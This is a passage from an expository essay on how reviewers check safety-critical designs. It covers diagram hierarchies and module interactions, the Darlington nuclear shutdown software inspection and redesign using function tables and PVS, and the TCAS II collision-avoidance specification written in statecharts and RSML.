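|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Total time | 54 s | 118 s |
| Search | 28 s | 45 s |
| Inference | 25 s | 78 s |
| Rated difficulty (0 to 4) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Of the 46 participants, 29 were less accurate on the global statements, and the other 17 did equally well on both kinds.

The figure of 73.9% is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who guessed every time would be right about half the time. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for only about 48% of the global statements:

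0.48 + 0.52 / 2 = 0.74

The same calculation gives about 96% for the local statements.

For global statements, people spent 17 seconds more on searching and 53 seconds more on inference, so a tool that took them straight to the right fragments would have removed only part of the difficulty. Many tools did not provide even that shortcut. Figl and colleagues compared 31 process modelling tools and found that almost all showed the hierarchy as a list of names, and users typically had to open the diagrams by hand to see how they were related.

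The study had no flat version of the diagram, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from splitting it. Two activities that are far apart may also be hard to relate on a single sheet. The notation may have added to the difficulty, because no lines joined the fragments. For example, loading a container onto a forklift truck in one fragment changes the container's state to "lifted", which allows the scanning fragment to begin. To see the connection, the reader had to match the word "lifted" in two files.

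Professional reviewers would have more practice and more than two minutes, but nobody would tell them which two activities to compare. About a quarter of the answers to global questions were wrong even though the whole system had only 41 activities.

### The size of a three-level hierarchy

Suppose engineers keep every view to 50 elements, which is within the range Störrle recommends, and every element on the top two levels opens into its own view.

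| Level | Views | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 50 |
| Middle | 50 | 2,500 |
| Bottom | 2,500 | 125,000 |

Someone with a local question about one of the 125,000 elements at the bottom can choose a box in the top view, choose another in the middle view, and read the answer in the bottom view. At 15 minutes a view, that takes 45 minutes. If the 2,500 bottom views were unordered, they would need more than 300 hours on average to find the right one, because they would have to read about half of the views.

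A complete reading is another matter:

(1 + 50 + 2,500) × 15 minutes = 2,551 × 15 minutes ≈ 640 hours

Hierarchy shortens the search for one answer, but it makes a complete reading about 13 hours longer because the reader also has to read the top and middle views. The complete reading takes about 638 hours, or 16 weeks full-time, compared with 625 hours for the unordered pile.

A reviewer could save nearly 13 hours by leaving a box on the top view closed, because each box leads to one middle view and 50 bottom views. But the reviewer would then be relying on the box's label as evidence that nothing inside could contribute to the hazard. That is justified only if someone has read the contents or there is some other reason to trust the label.

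The calculation also overstates how much a hierarchy can hold, because it counts lines and labels as elements that open into further views. In the Störrle diagram described earlier, 18 of the 63 elements were shapes. At that rate, a view of 50 elements has about 14 boxes, and the third level holds only 14 × 14 × 50 = 9,800 elements. Engineers would need a fourth level to hold as much as the table shows, and the experiments on state diagrams suggest that deeper nesting makes a diagram harder to understand.

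Reading every view would still not answer the global questions. Fifty modules on the top view form

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs

that might interact. At 15 minutes a pair, checking them would take another 306 hours. If reviewers were no more accurate than the participants in Schreiber and colleagues' study, they would be wrong about some 320 of the pairs. They might well be more accurate, but checking pairs would also miss any hazard that needs three modules, and there are 19,600 sets of three.

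Most pairs of modules in a real system do not interact, and a matrix of the 50 modules would let a reviewer quickly find the pairs with a drawn connection. The reviewer can safely ignore the remaining pairs only if the drawing includes every way one module can affect another.

### Two correct modules that are unsafe together

Questions about hazards are often global because a hazard is usually a condition of the whole plant, vehicle or service, such as an overheated reactor, and several modules may affect it. Engineers draw module boundaries for other reasons, such as dividing work between teams or making later changes easier, so one module may not contain everything relevant to a hazard.

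In an invented example, a plant has an emergency battery that stores 100 units of energy. After a power cut, a cooling module runs a pump, which needs 50 units to bring the reactor to a safe temperature. A ventilation module runs fans to keep the air breathable. Each module's specification allows it to take up to 60 units from the battery.

The reviewer of the cooling module confirms that it never takes more than 60 units and that 50 are enough to cool the reactor. The reviewer of the ventilation module confirms that the fans never take more than 60. Both are right, but if the fans take their 60 units first, only 40 remain for cooling, so the pump stops early and the reactor overheats.

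Testing each module on its own would not reveal the problem, because each would start with a full battery. The top view might not reveal it either:

```
  +---------+     +---------+     +-------------+
  | Cooling |<----| Battery |---->| Ventilation |
  +---------+     +---------+     +-------------+
```

The top view shows that the two modules share a battery, but the numbers that make this dangerous are inside the boxes, because whoever drew the view treated them as detail. Abstraction is supposed to hide what a reviewer's question does not need, but the person drawing the hierarchy has to decide what to hide before knowing every question a reviewer will ask.

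### When interfaces make a global question local

Defenders of modular design can fairly reply that the engineers in this example failed to state a proper interface. Limiting the fans to 40 units and the pump to 60 removes the hazard and most of the need to examine the system as a whole. One reviewer checks that the fans never exceed 40 units, another checks that the pump needs no more than 60, and someone adds the two limits. With 50 modules on the battery, that person adds 50 numbers instead of examining 1,225 pairs.

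This works only if the modules' guarantees together rule out the hazard, and someone has to show that they do. That check still covers the whole system, but it is much smaller because the reviewer can do it from the interfaces without reading the 125,000 elements inside. It is easy for energy because the reviewer can add up the modules' limits. It is harder when the hazard depends on the order of events. If one module raises an alarm and another can cancel it, adding up limits won't show whether an operator always hears it, so the reviewer has to work through the possible sequences.

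Each module's guarantee must also hold when something fails. A review might establish that the ventilation software switches the fans off at 40 units, but a stuck relay could leave them running. A separate device that cuts power to the fans at 40 units would protect the pump even if the software failed. The limits also depend on the battery starting full, so the engineers must assign a module or maintenance procedure to keep it charged.

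The hardest condition to meet is that the interfaces cover every way the modules affect one another. In Parnas's approach, which engineers later used to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, an interface reveals as little as possible about a module so that programmers can change its inside freely. A programmer who calls the ventilation module to start the fans doesn't need to know how much energy they use, but a safety reviewer does. An interface can therefore be excellent for maintaining the software and still omit information the safety review needs.

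Some effects may not appear in any interface. Suppose the engineers set the energy limits correctly but put the fans' motor and the pump's electronics in the same cabinet. The motor heats the cabinet, the electronics shut down, and the pump stops even though the battery has plenty of energy left. No software diagram would show this connection at any level of the hierarchy, and a reviewer would have to look at the cabinet plans to find it.

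## The Darlington reactor shutdown software

In the late 1980s the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, Canada, was ready to start up, but its regulator did not know how to judge the software that would shut the reactors down in an emergency. Ontario Hydro, the utility that owned the station, had installed two independent shutdown systems. They were the first in Canada to rely entirely on software to determine when to shut down, or "trip", a reactor. One had about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and the other about 13,000 lines of Pascal. Each read sensors and tripped the reactor if the readings went outside safe limits. Separate computers ran the plant from day to day, which kept the shutdown software small.

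The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never evaluated a system like this. According to *Parnas Tables*, Kelly's talk about his year on the inspection, the programs worked in 1987 and engineers had tested them extensively, but many design documents did not exist, and the Board had little confidence in the product, the process or the people. Ontario Hydro had already tried a verification method based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and it had proved inadequate. To advise it, the Board hired David Parnas, whose 1972 paper proposed information hiding. Kelly recalls that Ontario Hydro "reluctantly" agreed to Parnas's procedure.

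### Three teams and a walkthrough

*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure that Ontario Hydro and the reactors' manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, followed for each shutdown system.

1. One team wrote a mathematically precise description of how the system should behave, in the form of function tables. They worked from the existing requirements and design documents and from experts' knowledge of the reactors.
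2. Another team wrote function tables for every subprogram in the code. These tables gave the outputs directly in terms of the inputs, without the intermediate variables that programmers use along the way.
3. A team that had not written the code tables compared the two sets. Where the mathematics differed, analysts had to work out whether the behaviour differed too.
4. The company's representatives presented the results to the Board in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant to the Board as moderator.

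*Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) reports that Parnas wanted the requirements tables written without reference to the code. Otherwise, a mistake in the code could have appeared in both sets of tables, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

The division of labour also deals with a weakness of ordinary reviews. In his lecture *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, Parnas (2005) points out that reviewers can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing, and that nobody reviews their approval. He recommends making reviewers produce something specific. At Darlington, each inspector had to deliver a table or a comparison, which someone else could check.

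### A function table from three lines of code

Here are three invented lines of trip logic. They use the pressure limits from a simplified Darlington example.

```
margin = pressure - 2400
if margin >= 50 then trip = on
if margin <= 0  then trip = off
```

To write the function table, an inspector replaces "margin" with what it stands for and works out the result for every combination of pressure and previous signal.

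| Pressure | Trip signal was off | Trip signal was on |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 or less | off | off |
| More than 2,400 but less than 2,450 | off | on |
| 2,450 or more | on | on |

No line of the code mentions the middle row. A pressure of 2,425 satisfies neither "if", so the computer leaves the signal as it was. Someone reading the code could easily miss this, but someone filling in the table has to deal with it, because the conditions c₁ to cₙ in a function table must meet two rules:

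- Completeness: c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ is always true, so every input fits at least one row.
- Disjointness: cᵢ and cⱼ are never true together when i ≠ j, so no input fits two rows.

In this case the middle row is there deliberately, to keep the signal from switching repeatedly on and off when the pressure stays close to a limit. But a reviewer has to notice the row before they can judge whether it is right.

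Comparing tables also exposes smaller slips. If the programmer had typed "<" instead of "<=" in the last line, the top row of the code table would cover only pressures below 2,400. After a trip, the signal would then stay on at a pressure of exactly 2,400, but the requirements table specifies that it should be off.

In *Application of Tabular Methods to the Specification and Verification*, Lawford, Froebel and Moum (2001) describe a missing condition that engineers found during the software's later redesign. Some of the trip logic applies only at high power, so a routine switches it on when power reaches one threshold and off when power falls to a lower one. Several sensors needed almost identical routines, so a developer proposed one general routine that would take the two thresholds as inputs.

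| Power | This part of the trip logic |
|---|---|
| At or below the switch-off threshold | off |
| Between the two thresholds | as before |
| At or above the switch-on threshold | on |

If the switch-off threshold is 60 and the switch-on threshold is 70, every power level fits exactly one row. But if someone reuses the routine and enters the thresholds the wrong way round, a power of 65 is below the switch-off threshold and above the switch-on threshold, so the table requires the logic to be both off and on.

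An automatic check for disjointness failed on this case. The developer had assumed that the switch-on threshold would always be the higher one but had not written this down. One remedy was to put the assumption into the routine's definition, so that the checking software would require a proof of it wherever another part of the program used the routine.

The two rules apply only to the inputs that someone has listed. If the requirements team and the programmer both forgot that the reactor should also trip on high temperature, their tables could be complete, disjoint and identical, and the reactor would still be unprotected against overheating.

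### 34 lines, 21 pages

Kelly's talk includes the source code of a FORTRAN routine that averages power readings. Only 34 of its 433 lines are executable, and most of the rest are comments and declarations. He estimates that the function tables for those 34 lines would fill about 21 pages. The complete set of tables filled 24 two-inch binders, or about four feet of shelf. These figures, like the costs below, come from one participant.

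These tables were far longer than the code, unlike most diagrams of software. The extra length made each entry simpler, so a reader could check one row without remembering what the program had done earlier.

For the cost of the work, Kelly gives this calculation:

60 × 60 × 52 × 100 = $18.7 million

He rounds the result to $18 million and doesn't label the factors, but they are probably 60 people working 60 hours a week for 52 weeks at $100 an hour. That makes 187,200 person-hours, or more than nine per line of code. At the rates Fagan gave for systems software, a four-person team would need about 1,170 person-hours to inspect 20,000 lines, so the Darlington inspection took about 160 times as many person-hours. But Fagan's teams were looking for errors and did not try to prove that the code matched its requirements in every case.

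The inspectors worked by hand with almost no software support, sharing spreadsheets over a network of Macs. Parnas had written that inspectors need quiet time to think, with breaks, evenings and weekends off. Kelly says he and many others worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, and that a break was usually a trip to a convenience store for a snack. Tired people make mistakes in tables too, which is a reason to give more weight to the independent comparison than to any single page.

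Ontario Hydro had a financial reason to accept the cost of the inspection. Kelly estimates that interest on the station's construction debt came to about $1.8 million a day, using the lower of two estimates of the construction cost. At that rate, the inspection cost as much as ten days' delay, which was cheap as long as it did not hold up the licence. But Wassyng and colleagues report that the delay in getting approval was extremely costly.

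### A licence that allowed no changes

In 1990 the Board concluded that the shutdown software was safe to use and licensed the station for a limited number of years. It allowed no changes to the software during that time and required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

The ban followed from how the inspectors had established that the software was safe, using tables that described one version of the code. After even a small change, the Board would have struggled to judge the new version without repeating the whole inspection. The original design did not confine the effects of a change to one module, so nobody could easily show that the rest of the tables still matched the code.

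Kelly called this the "not-so-good news" because the company had already spent more than $18 million on proving the software correct and now had to rewrite it. The Board's position is easier to defend if the licence is seen as covering decades of operation. Engineers would eventually have to change the software, and each change would have presented the Board with the same problem.

### Whether the inspection made the reactor safer

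Kelly puts the spending at more than $30 million, with "no increase in safety". Parnas reports that inspectors found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing. He says only that the figure comes from a "nuclear plant", but later in the same lecture he names Darlington as a place where "we found serious errors" in programs that engineers had tested for years.

Some discrepancies between two tables don't matter. Lawford and colleagues give an example from the redesign, using the pressure limits above. In it, the reactor has tripped and the pressure falls to 2,400.5. Under the requirements table, the trip signal should stay on because the pressure is still above 2,400. The software drops the fraction, so it treats the pressure as 2,400 and turns the signal off. This difference between the tables has no practical effect because the sensors are only accurate to within 5 units.

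Parnas does not say how many of the 218 were like this and how many could have prevented a shutdown. Kelly doesn't settle this either. Under the heading "Misconceptions - Issues", he quotes one claim that a coding error would not affect safety and another that one did, but he doesn't say which he disputes.

The two verdicts may be compatible. The station had two shutdown systems with different hardware, programming languages and ways of stopping the reactor. If one had a serious error, the other would probably still have worked, so the error might have added little to the risk of an accident. Correcting it would then have improved the software a good deal but made the plant only slightly safer.

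Kelly's verdict also leaves out the value of knowing the software's risk. The software worked before the inspection, but the Board did not know how risky it was. Even if the inspection had led to no changes in the code, it would have given the Board grounds for a decision, which years of testing had not done. Kelly comes close to accepting this when he concludes that correct software is not enough and that engineers must demonstrate its correctness.

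His criticism of what the inspection left out is stronger. The tables covered the programs' logic, but not the kernel (the core of the operating system), the compiler that translated the programs for the machine, or the timing, which matters because a program that reaches the right decision too late does not protect a reactor. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), an outside survey of twelve projects including Darlington, supports him on this point. It calls run-time environments and hardware "holes" in the use of mathematical methods, and gives real-time performance as an example. It also found no generally accepted way to model the costs of such work, so it cannot settle whether $18 million or $30 million was too much.

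Wassyng and colleagues blame much of the difficulty on the inspection starting only after the software was finished. The inspectors had to work back from code to something close to requirements in one large step. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, say that people often cite the cost of the inspection as a reason to dismiss function tables. They reply that no other mathematical method would have done better on finished code. That is plausible, but they have no comparison to support it.

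Parnas, Kelly and Wassyng all have a stake in how the procedure is judged. Parnas designed it, Kelly spent a year carrying it out by hand, and Wassyng consulted for the utility from 1989 to 2002.

Parnas also reports that 15 years of active use and change revealed only one further error. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shutdown system spends nearly all its time waiting, so years of service may exercise its trip logic very little. The 15 years before his lecture also include the redesign, so the record may cover more than the inspected code.

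### The redesign

Ontario Hydro finished redesigning the software for both systems in early 1999. This time the engineers wrote function tables for the requirements and the design before anyone wrote the code. They checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design, two smaller steps that replaced the single large one from code to requirements.

They organised the new design around information hiding, working from a list of changes they expected. They also specified constants as ranges instead of fixed values. If verifiers showed that the program worked for every value in a range, engineers could change the constant within that range without verifying the program again.

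The main equation that the verifiers had to prove was

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The right-hand side runs from right to left. IN turns conditions in the plant into numbers in the computer, SOF is what the software does with those numbers, and OUT turns the results into actions in the plant. REQ defines which actions the conditions require. The software is correct if IN, SOF and OUT, applied in that order, produce the actions that REQ defines.

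Lawford and Wassyng illustrate IN with a coolant temperature of 500.3 kelvin. A sensor converts it to 3.4 volts, and a converter turns the voltage into the number 2,785. A small module then turns 2,785 back into 500 kelvin for the rest of the software. If the station buys a different sensor, only that module has to change. The rest of the program uses kelvin, as the requirements do, so the two are easier to compare.

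Even so, nobody could prove the equation for a whole system at once. One of the two systems had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 280 subprograms in 60 modules. The verifiers split the proof into blocks, each covering a few functions. The design often divided the work differently from the requirements, so no block in one matched a block in the other. In those cases, the designers rewrote the relevant requirements tables to follow the shape of the design. The verifiers compared the design with the rewritten tables, and the rewritten tables with the originals.

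For most blocks they used PVS, a theorem prover, which helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step. Custom software read the function tables directly from the word-processor documents that everyone on the project used and turned the tables into theorems for PVS. When a proof failed, the unproved part often pointed to an input that the design handled incorrectly.

One failure concerned a status flag that the computer sent out every five seconds. The flag was meant to be on if the pressure had caused a trip at any time since the last message. The designers put the logic in two places. The main program turned the flag off after each message, and a separate routine turned it on when the pressure was 2,450 or more and otherwise left it alone. Lawford and colleagues show how this could go wrong:

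| Event | Trip signal | Status flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure reaches 2,460 | on | on |
| Pressure falls to 2,430 | on | on |
| Computer sends the message and clears the flag | on | off |
| Pressure stays at 2,430 | on | off |

The flag could then report no trip for as long as the pressure stayed between 2,400 and 2,450, even though the trip signal was still on. Someone can find the fault only by considering the trip rule, the flag routine and the main program together. Lawford and colleagues say thorough testing should also have found it, but the proof revealed it before anyone wrote the code.

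PVS handled roughly 70% of the more than 200 blocks. People wrote the arguments for the rest by hand, including the blocks that depended on timing or on the order in which the main program ran its parts. They also redid by hand everything the software tools had done. Regulators give little credit to a tool that could let an error through on its own, unless someone has verified the tool to the same standard as the reactor software.

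One person completed the proofs for each system in less than two weeks, but the documents took much longer. For each system, the requirements ran to about 400 pages, the design to more than 500 and the verification report to more than 600. Wassyng and colleagues call the new method much more effective than the original inspection, but give no total cost to compare with Kelly's.

The engineers also made the tables easier to read by letting a cell contain a plain phrase, such as "NOP Abnormal 1 setpoint is requested" (NOP stands for neutron overpower), and defining the phrase exactly in a small table elsewhere. That table covered all four combinations of an ON and an OFF button, including the case where an operator presses both, which it defined as "requested". Wassyng and Lawford say these phrases were decisive in persuading nuclear engineers to accept the tables. The phrases worked like labels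 on closed boxes in a hierarchy, except that someone had written down and checked exactly what each one meant.

The biggest improvement in later reviews was that engineers could rerun all the PVS proofs overnight after any change to the requirements, the design or the verification documents, and see which ones failed. After such a change, the 1990 inspectors would have had to go back to the binders.

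### Auditing a slice

The Board read only part of the redesigned software. It agreed in principle to the development process beforehand, and when the work was finished, it chose a slice of the product and had the developers walk through it. Wassyng and colleagues do not define a slice precisely, but it probably means one function followed from its requirements through the design to the code.

The developers could not predict which slice the Board would choose, so they could not save their careful work for that slice. Wassyng and colleagues argue that if the people and the process have already passed inspection, reviewing a representative slice should be enough to judge whether the whole system is dependable and correct.

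A simple calculation suggests that this claims too much. Suppose a design has 200 blocks, and the regulator picks ten at random and notices every fault in them. If careless work has left faults in 40 of the blocks, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191) ≈ 90%

If only one of the 200 blocks is faulty, a slice of 10 has a 5% chance of including it. A slice is therefore good evidence of the general standard of the work but poor evidence that no dangerous fault exists, and one fault may be enough to make a shutdown system unsafe.

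The parts of a real slice are connected, so the regulator can check that one stage leads to the next, which a random sample of scattered blocks would not show. But the slice may not be typical of the rest of the software, especially if one careful engineer wrote most of it. It can also miss a fault that depends on something outside it. For example, a regulator who followed the status flag through its own routine, but left out the main program that cleared it, would have found nothing wrong.

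Lawford and Wassyng point out that a regulator can now "audit everything" by rerunning the tools. At Darlington, this would have covered the 70% of blocks that PVS had checked, but people would still have had to read the timing arguments. Rerunning the tools would also have repeated any mistake in the requirements tables, because every proof started from those tables.

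## The TCAS II collision-avoidance specification

The Darlington inspectors relied on tables, but in the early 1990s Nancy Leveson's research group at the University of California, Irvine, used both tables and drawings to specify TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The group asked pilots, airlines and equipment makers to review the specification.

The system was TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells them to climb or descend. It works independently of air traffic controllers on the ground. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements specification for process-control systems*, describe how it handles another aircraft:

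1. It classes the aircraft as a threat, a potential threat, proximate traffic or other traffic. It can do this for up to 30 aircraft at once.
2. For a threat, it projects both flight paths to the point where the aircraft will be closest. It works out the vertical gap if its own pilot climbs and if its own pilot descends, and picks the larger.
3. It chooses the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps a safe distance. This may be only a limit on vertical speed, or it may be a climb or descent at 1,500 feet a minute.
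4. It sends the other aircraft a message that restricts its choice. If one aircraft is going to climb, the message is "don't climb".
5. If the other aircraft moves in a way that defeats the plan, it raises the rate to 2,500 feet a minute or reverses direction.

The official description of TCAS II dated from 1983. It mixed English with about 300 pages of pseudocode, text that resembles a program but does not run. Engineers had revised it extensively six times without recording why they made each decision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found it hard to certify equipment without a proper statement of requirements. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began to write one in English, while Leveson's group began a mathematically precise version as a research experiment. The committee then abandoned its own version and adopted the experimental one. By 1993 the specification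 was about 400 pages long, according to *TCAS specification*, a slide from a later University of Washington study.

### Statecharts

The drawings in the specification are based on statecharts. An ordinary state diagram needs a separate box for every combination of conditions the system can be in. In *Statecharts*, Harel (1987) extended these diagrams with hierarchy, concurrency and communication, which makes drawings of large systems much more compact. Harel recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that he developed the language while working closely with engineers. UML later adopted it, according to lecture slides from the IT University of Copenhagen.

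In a simplified part of TCAS II, the system must not advise a climb that the aircraft is too high or too slow to make, or a descent close to the ground. It separately tracks whether it may advise a faster climb or descent.

```
                 +- On --------------------------------------------------+
                 | Climb       : Descend     : Fast climb  : Fast descent|
  +-----+        | +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ |
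  |     |--on--->| | allowed | : | allowed | : | allowed | : | allowed | |
  | Off |        | +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ |
  |     |<--off--|   |     ^   :   |     ^   :   |     ^   :   |     ^   |
  +-----+        |   v     |   :   v     |   :   v     |   :   v     |   |
                 | +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ |
                 | | barred  | : | barred  | : | barred  | : | barred  | |
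                 | +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ : +---------+ |
                 +-------------------------------------------------------+
```

"On" is a superstate, which means it contains other states. The arrow from its border to "Off" applies to every state inside it. Dotted lines divide "On" into four parallel parts, and while the system is on, it is in one state from each part. The system starts with all four manoeuvres allowed.

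A flat diagram would need a box for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, plus one for "Off". If only one part changes at a time, each of the 16 boxes has four arrows to other combinations and one to "Off", and the "Off" box has one arrow for turning the system on.

| | Flat diagram | Statechart |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes for simple states | 16 + 1 = 17 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Arrows | 64 + 16 + 1 = 81 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

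A fifth part with two states would raise the flat diagram to 33 boxes and the statechart to 11. The difference grows quickly in a real system. Thirty aircraft with four possible classes each have 4³⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion, but a statechart can show the four classes once, with a note that there are 30 copies. Leveson and colleagues estimate that TCAS II has at least 10⁴⁰ states, but their drawings of it show about 100, on five pages.

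The compact statechart also hides combinations that a reviewer might have questioned. Seven of the 16 bar a climb or a descent but allow the faster version of it, which looks wrong. A flat diagram would give each of these its own box, and a reviewer could ask how the system might get there. The statechart doesn't show them individually. Whether they can arise depends on the altitude limits attached to the arrows, which the drawing omits.

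### Moving the conditions into tables

Leveson's group started with statecharts but changed so much that they gave the result its own name, RSML (Requirements State Machine Language). The biggest change concerned the conditions on the arrows. One arrow in the specification downgrades an aircraft from a threat directly to other traffic. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* give the condition as a logical formula, which with shorter names reads:

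(lost ∧ ¬bearing) ∨ (lost ∧ ¬range) ∨ (lost ∧ bearing ∧ range ∧ ¬proximate ∧ ¬potential) ∨ ground

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". RSML sets out the same condition as an AND/OR table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's altitude reports have stopped | T | T | T | · |
| Its bearing (direction) is valid | F | · | T | · |
| Its range (distance) is valid | · | F | T | · |
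| It meets the test for proximate traffic | · | · | F | · |
| It meets the test for a potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| It is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

T means true, F means false, and a dot means the row does not matter. The system follows the arrow if every entry in at least one column matches. These four columns cover 45 of the 64 combinations of the six facts.

A pilot can read column 1 without knowing any logic, and can ask whether an aircraft should be downgraded from a threat to ordinary traffic because its altitude reports stopped and its bearing is unreliable. Leveson and colleagues found that the dots also help, because experts noticed omissions when they had to consider each "does not matter" explicitly.

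### What the reviewers' complaints changed

The group first wrote the conditions as formulas, which seemed natural to them, and the reviewers told them to come up with something else. They then tried replacing parts of the formulas with English phrases, but the logic was just as tangled. While working on the replacement, they found mistakes in their formulas that they had not noticed. Once the group switched to tables, experts quickly found errors in the specification after only a ten-minute introduction, though some of them knew little or nothing about computers.

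The group also came to hide less detail. Their early drafts hid as much as possible at each level of the hierarchy, which was meant to give readers digestible pieces. But the conditions at one level often referred to states hidden at another, and readers could not follow them. The final version mostly has two levels, with a third in a few places so that each drawing fits on a page. Drawing a box around a group of states helped readers, but hiding the states inside it often made the specification harder to follow. This agrees with the experiments on process diagrams, in which people had trouble relating steps in different views.

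Many smaller changes were meant to help readers find things in a document of several hundred pages. The designers took labels off the arrows because they cluttered the drawings, and put page references underneath. Fold-out sheets kept the drawings visible while a reader looked up a condition elsewhere. The designers also marked each name with a small letter for its type and the page number of its definition. They drew a single shared line, called a transition bus, where nearly every state in a group had an arrow to every other. With six states, this replaces up to 30 arrows, but someone still has to write and review up to 30 conditions.

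They also changed the meaning of the drawings. Suppose an event x arrives. One part of the system responds by moving to a new state and sending out a second event, y. Another part has two arrows leaving its current state, one for x and one for y. Under the formal definition of statecharts that the group examined, the system could follow the arrow for y and ignore the one for x, even though x came first, which a reviewer would be unlikely to expect. In RSML the system finishes responding to x before it responds to y. However, two parts can then keep triggering each other forever, which the older definition ruled out. The group accepted that risk so that the drawings would match readers' expectations.

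The specification also covers failures in the equipment around TCAS II. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, has its own state diagram. It can send correct heights but report itself broken, send nothing, or, most dangerously, send wrong heights while reporting that it is working. Every input also has a form with a space for how to handle bad values. The form for another aircraft's identity code has a note that nobody had decided what to do if two aircraft had the same code. Anyone reading the pseudocode would have had to think of that question themselves.

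All this comes from the people who designed the language. They do not report how many errors the reviewers found, and they had no way to know how many the reviewers missed. They acknowledge that an experiment was still needed to test whether a notation closer to the experts' way of thinking helps them find errors.

The drawings also had to match equipment that was already flying. Leveson and colleagues say they first built a simple model, then had to complicate it to reproduce errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode. These changes made the specification more accurate but harder to read, and some of the parts that puzzled reviewers correctly described confusing features of the system itself.

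### Conflicts that a computer can find

An AND/OR table covers only one arrow, whereas a function table gives the output for every combination of inputs. A reviewer must therefore compare the AND/OR tables for all the arrows that leave a state on the same event, to check that together they are complete (no gaps) and disjoint (no conflicts), the same rules as at Darlington.

Without the potential-threat row in the table above, two classifications could apply to the same aircraft. If its altitude reports stopped while its bearing and range were still valid, and it met the test for a potential threat but not for proximate traffic, column 3 would class it as other traffic, and the arrow to "potential threat" would also apply. Each table would look reasonable on its own. A computer can find the conflict by combining the two conditions and looking for a case that satisfies both, without stepping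 through the 10⁴⁰ states.

Heimdahl and Leveson used automated checks of this kind on TCAS II and found a real conflict involving the sensitivity level, which sets how much airspace the system protects around its own aircraft. The slide *Deterministic transitions*, from the University of Washington study, shows that the system could move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5 under identical conditions. At level 2, TCAS II only points out nearby traffic, while at level 5 it can also tell the pilot to climb or descend. Two manufacturers could have followed the specification correctly and built equipment that behaved differently in the same emergency. The Washington researchers later used a different technique to search for every possible conflict of this type and found the same one.

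Human reviewers had probably missed the conflict. By late 1992 an independent team had compared the collision-avoidance logic with the pseudocode, while Leveson's group was still working on its analysis methods. A later edit could have introduced the conflict, but people could easily miss it because it appears only when two tables are compared.

Automated checks can raise false alarms, which someone then has to sort out. One TCAS II table has a row for "own aircraft is lower than the other" and another for "own aircraft is higher". A checker that treats the rows as unrelated will include the case where both are true, and may report a conflict that can never occur.

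RSML also has a type of arrow that returns to the state it came from when none of the other conditions holds. A check for gaps that counts this arrow will always pass, because the arrow covers every case the designers forgot. In those cases the system stays in its current state, which may or may not be safe.

### An experiment with twelve readers

In 2002, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson's *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* reported a small test of the features behind RSML. Six graduate students in computer science and six in aeronautics read specifications of aerospace systems. For each of six features, they received two to four versions with the same content, answered about twelve questions, and then ranked the versions. The questions required them to find, explain or change a rule, or to work out what the system would do.

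| Feature | What the 12 students did or preferred |
|---|---|
| Layout of the states (drawing, table or text) | 11 ranked the drawing or the table most readable; only 1 chose text |
| Conditions (table, text, circuit symbols or formula) | 9 ranked the AND/OR table most readable; 7 ranked the formula least readable |
| Macros (named conditions, defined elsewhere) | 5 found them more readable; 11 found them easier to edit |
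| Internal events (signals between parts of the system) | 7 found the version with events more readable; 11 could not edit it correctly |
| Hierarchy | All 12 found it easier to read than a flat version; 6 misread it without realising |
| Arrows grouped by where they start or where they end | 7 thought the two interchangeable |

The students' preferences about hierarchy and internal events were a poor guide to their performance. All of them liked the hierarchy, but half made mistakes with it that they did not make with the flat version. They did not know they needed help, so they had no reason to ask for it. Because there were only twelve students, the true share of people who would misread the hierarchy could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths, and even a fifth would be worrying in a safety review.

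Zimmerman and colleagues considered hierarchy essential for large systems, so they did not plan to study it further. They concluded that designers must define its meaning carefully. Hierarchy may well be essential, but that makes it more important to find out how people misread it.

The result for events matches experience with TCAS II. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, internal events caused most of the errors found in its specification. The 1992 drawings did not show the order of events well. Leveson's group had added a table of events at the back, but thought a picture would probably have been better.

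The experiment gives only modest support to AND/OR tables, which Leveson's group had invented. The students answered most of the questions about conditions correctly in every format. Four students failed to edit the formula, mostly because they mismatched brackets. But they had to write the conditions for a new mode, while students editing the table only had to add one requirement to an existing mode. The specifications were also tiny, with about ten states in one flat version, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

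They also report that, in their experience, experts rather than automated tools usually find the most serious errors in specifications. A checker can show that two rules conflict, but someone who understands flying has to decide which is right, or notice that both are wrong.

### When the drawing becomes the program

Manufacturers had to write TCAS II programs that matched the specification. Aviation and car companies now often generate the program from diagrams. In Simulink, engineers connect blocks that stand for calculations and can add statecharts with a companion tool, Stateflow. SCADE, which companies use for flight controls among other things, has similar diagrams. In both, a code generator translates the diagrams into a conventional programming language such as C.

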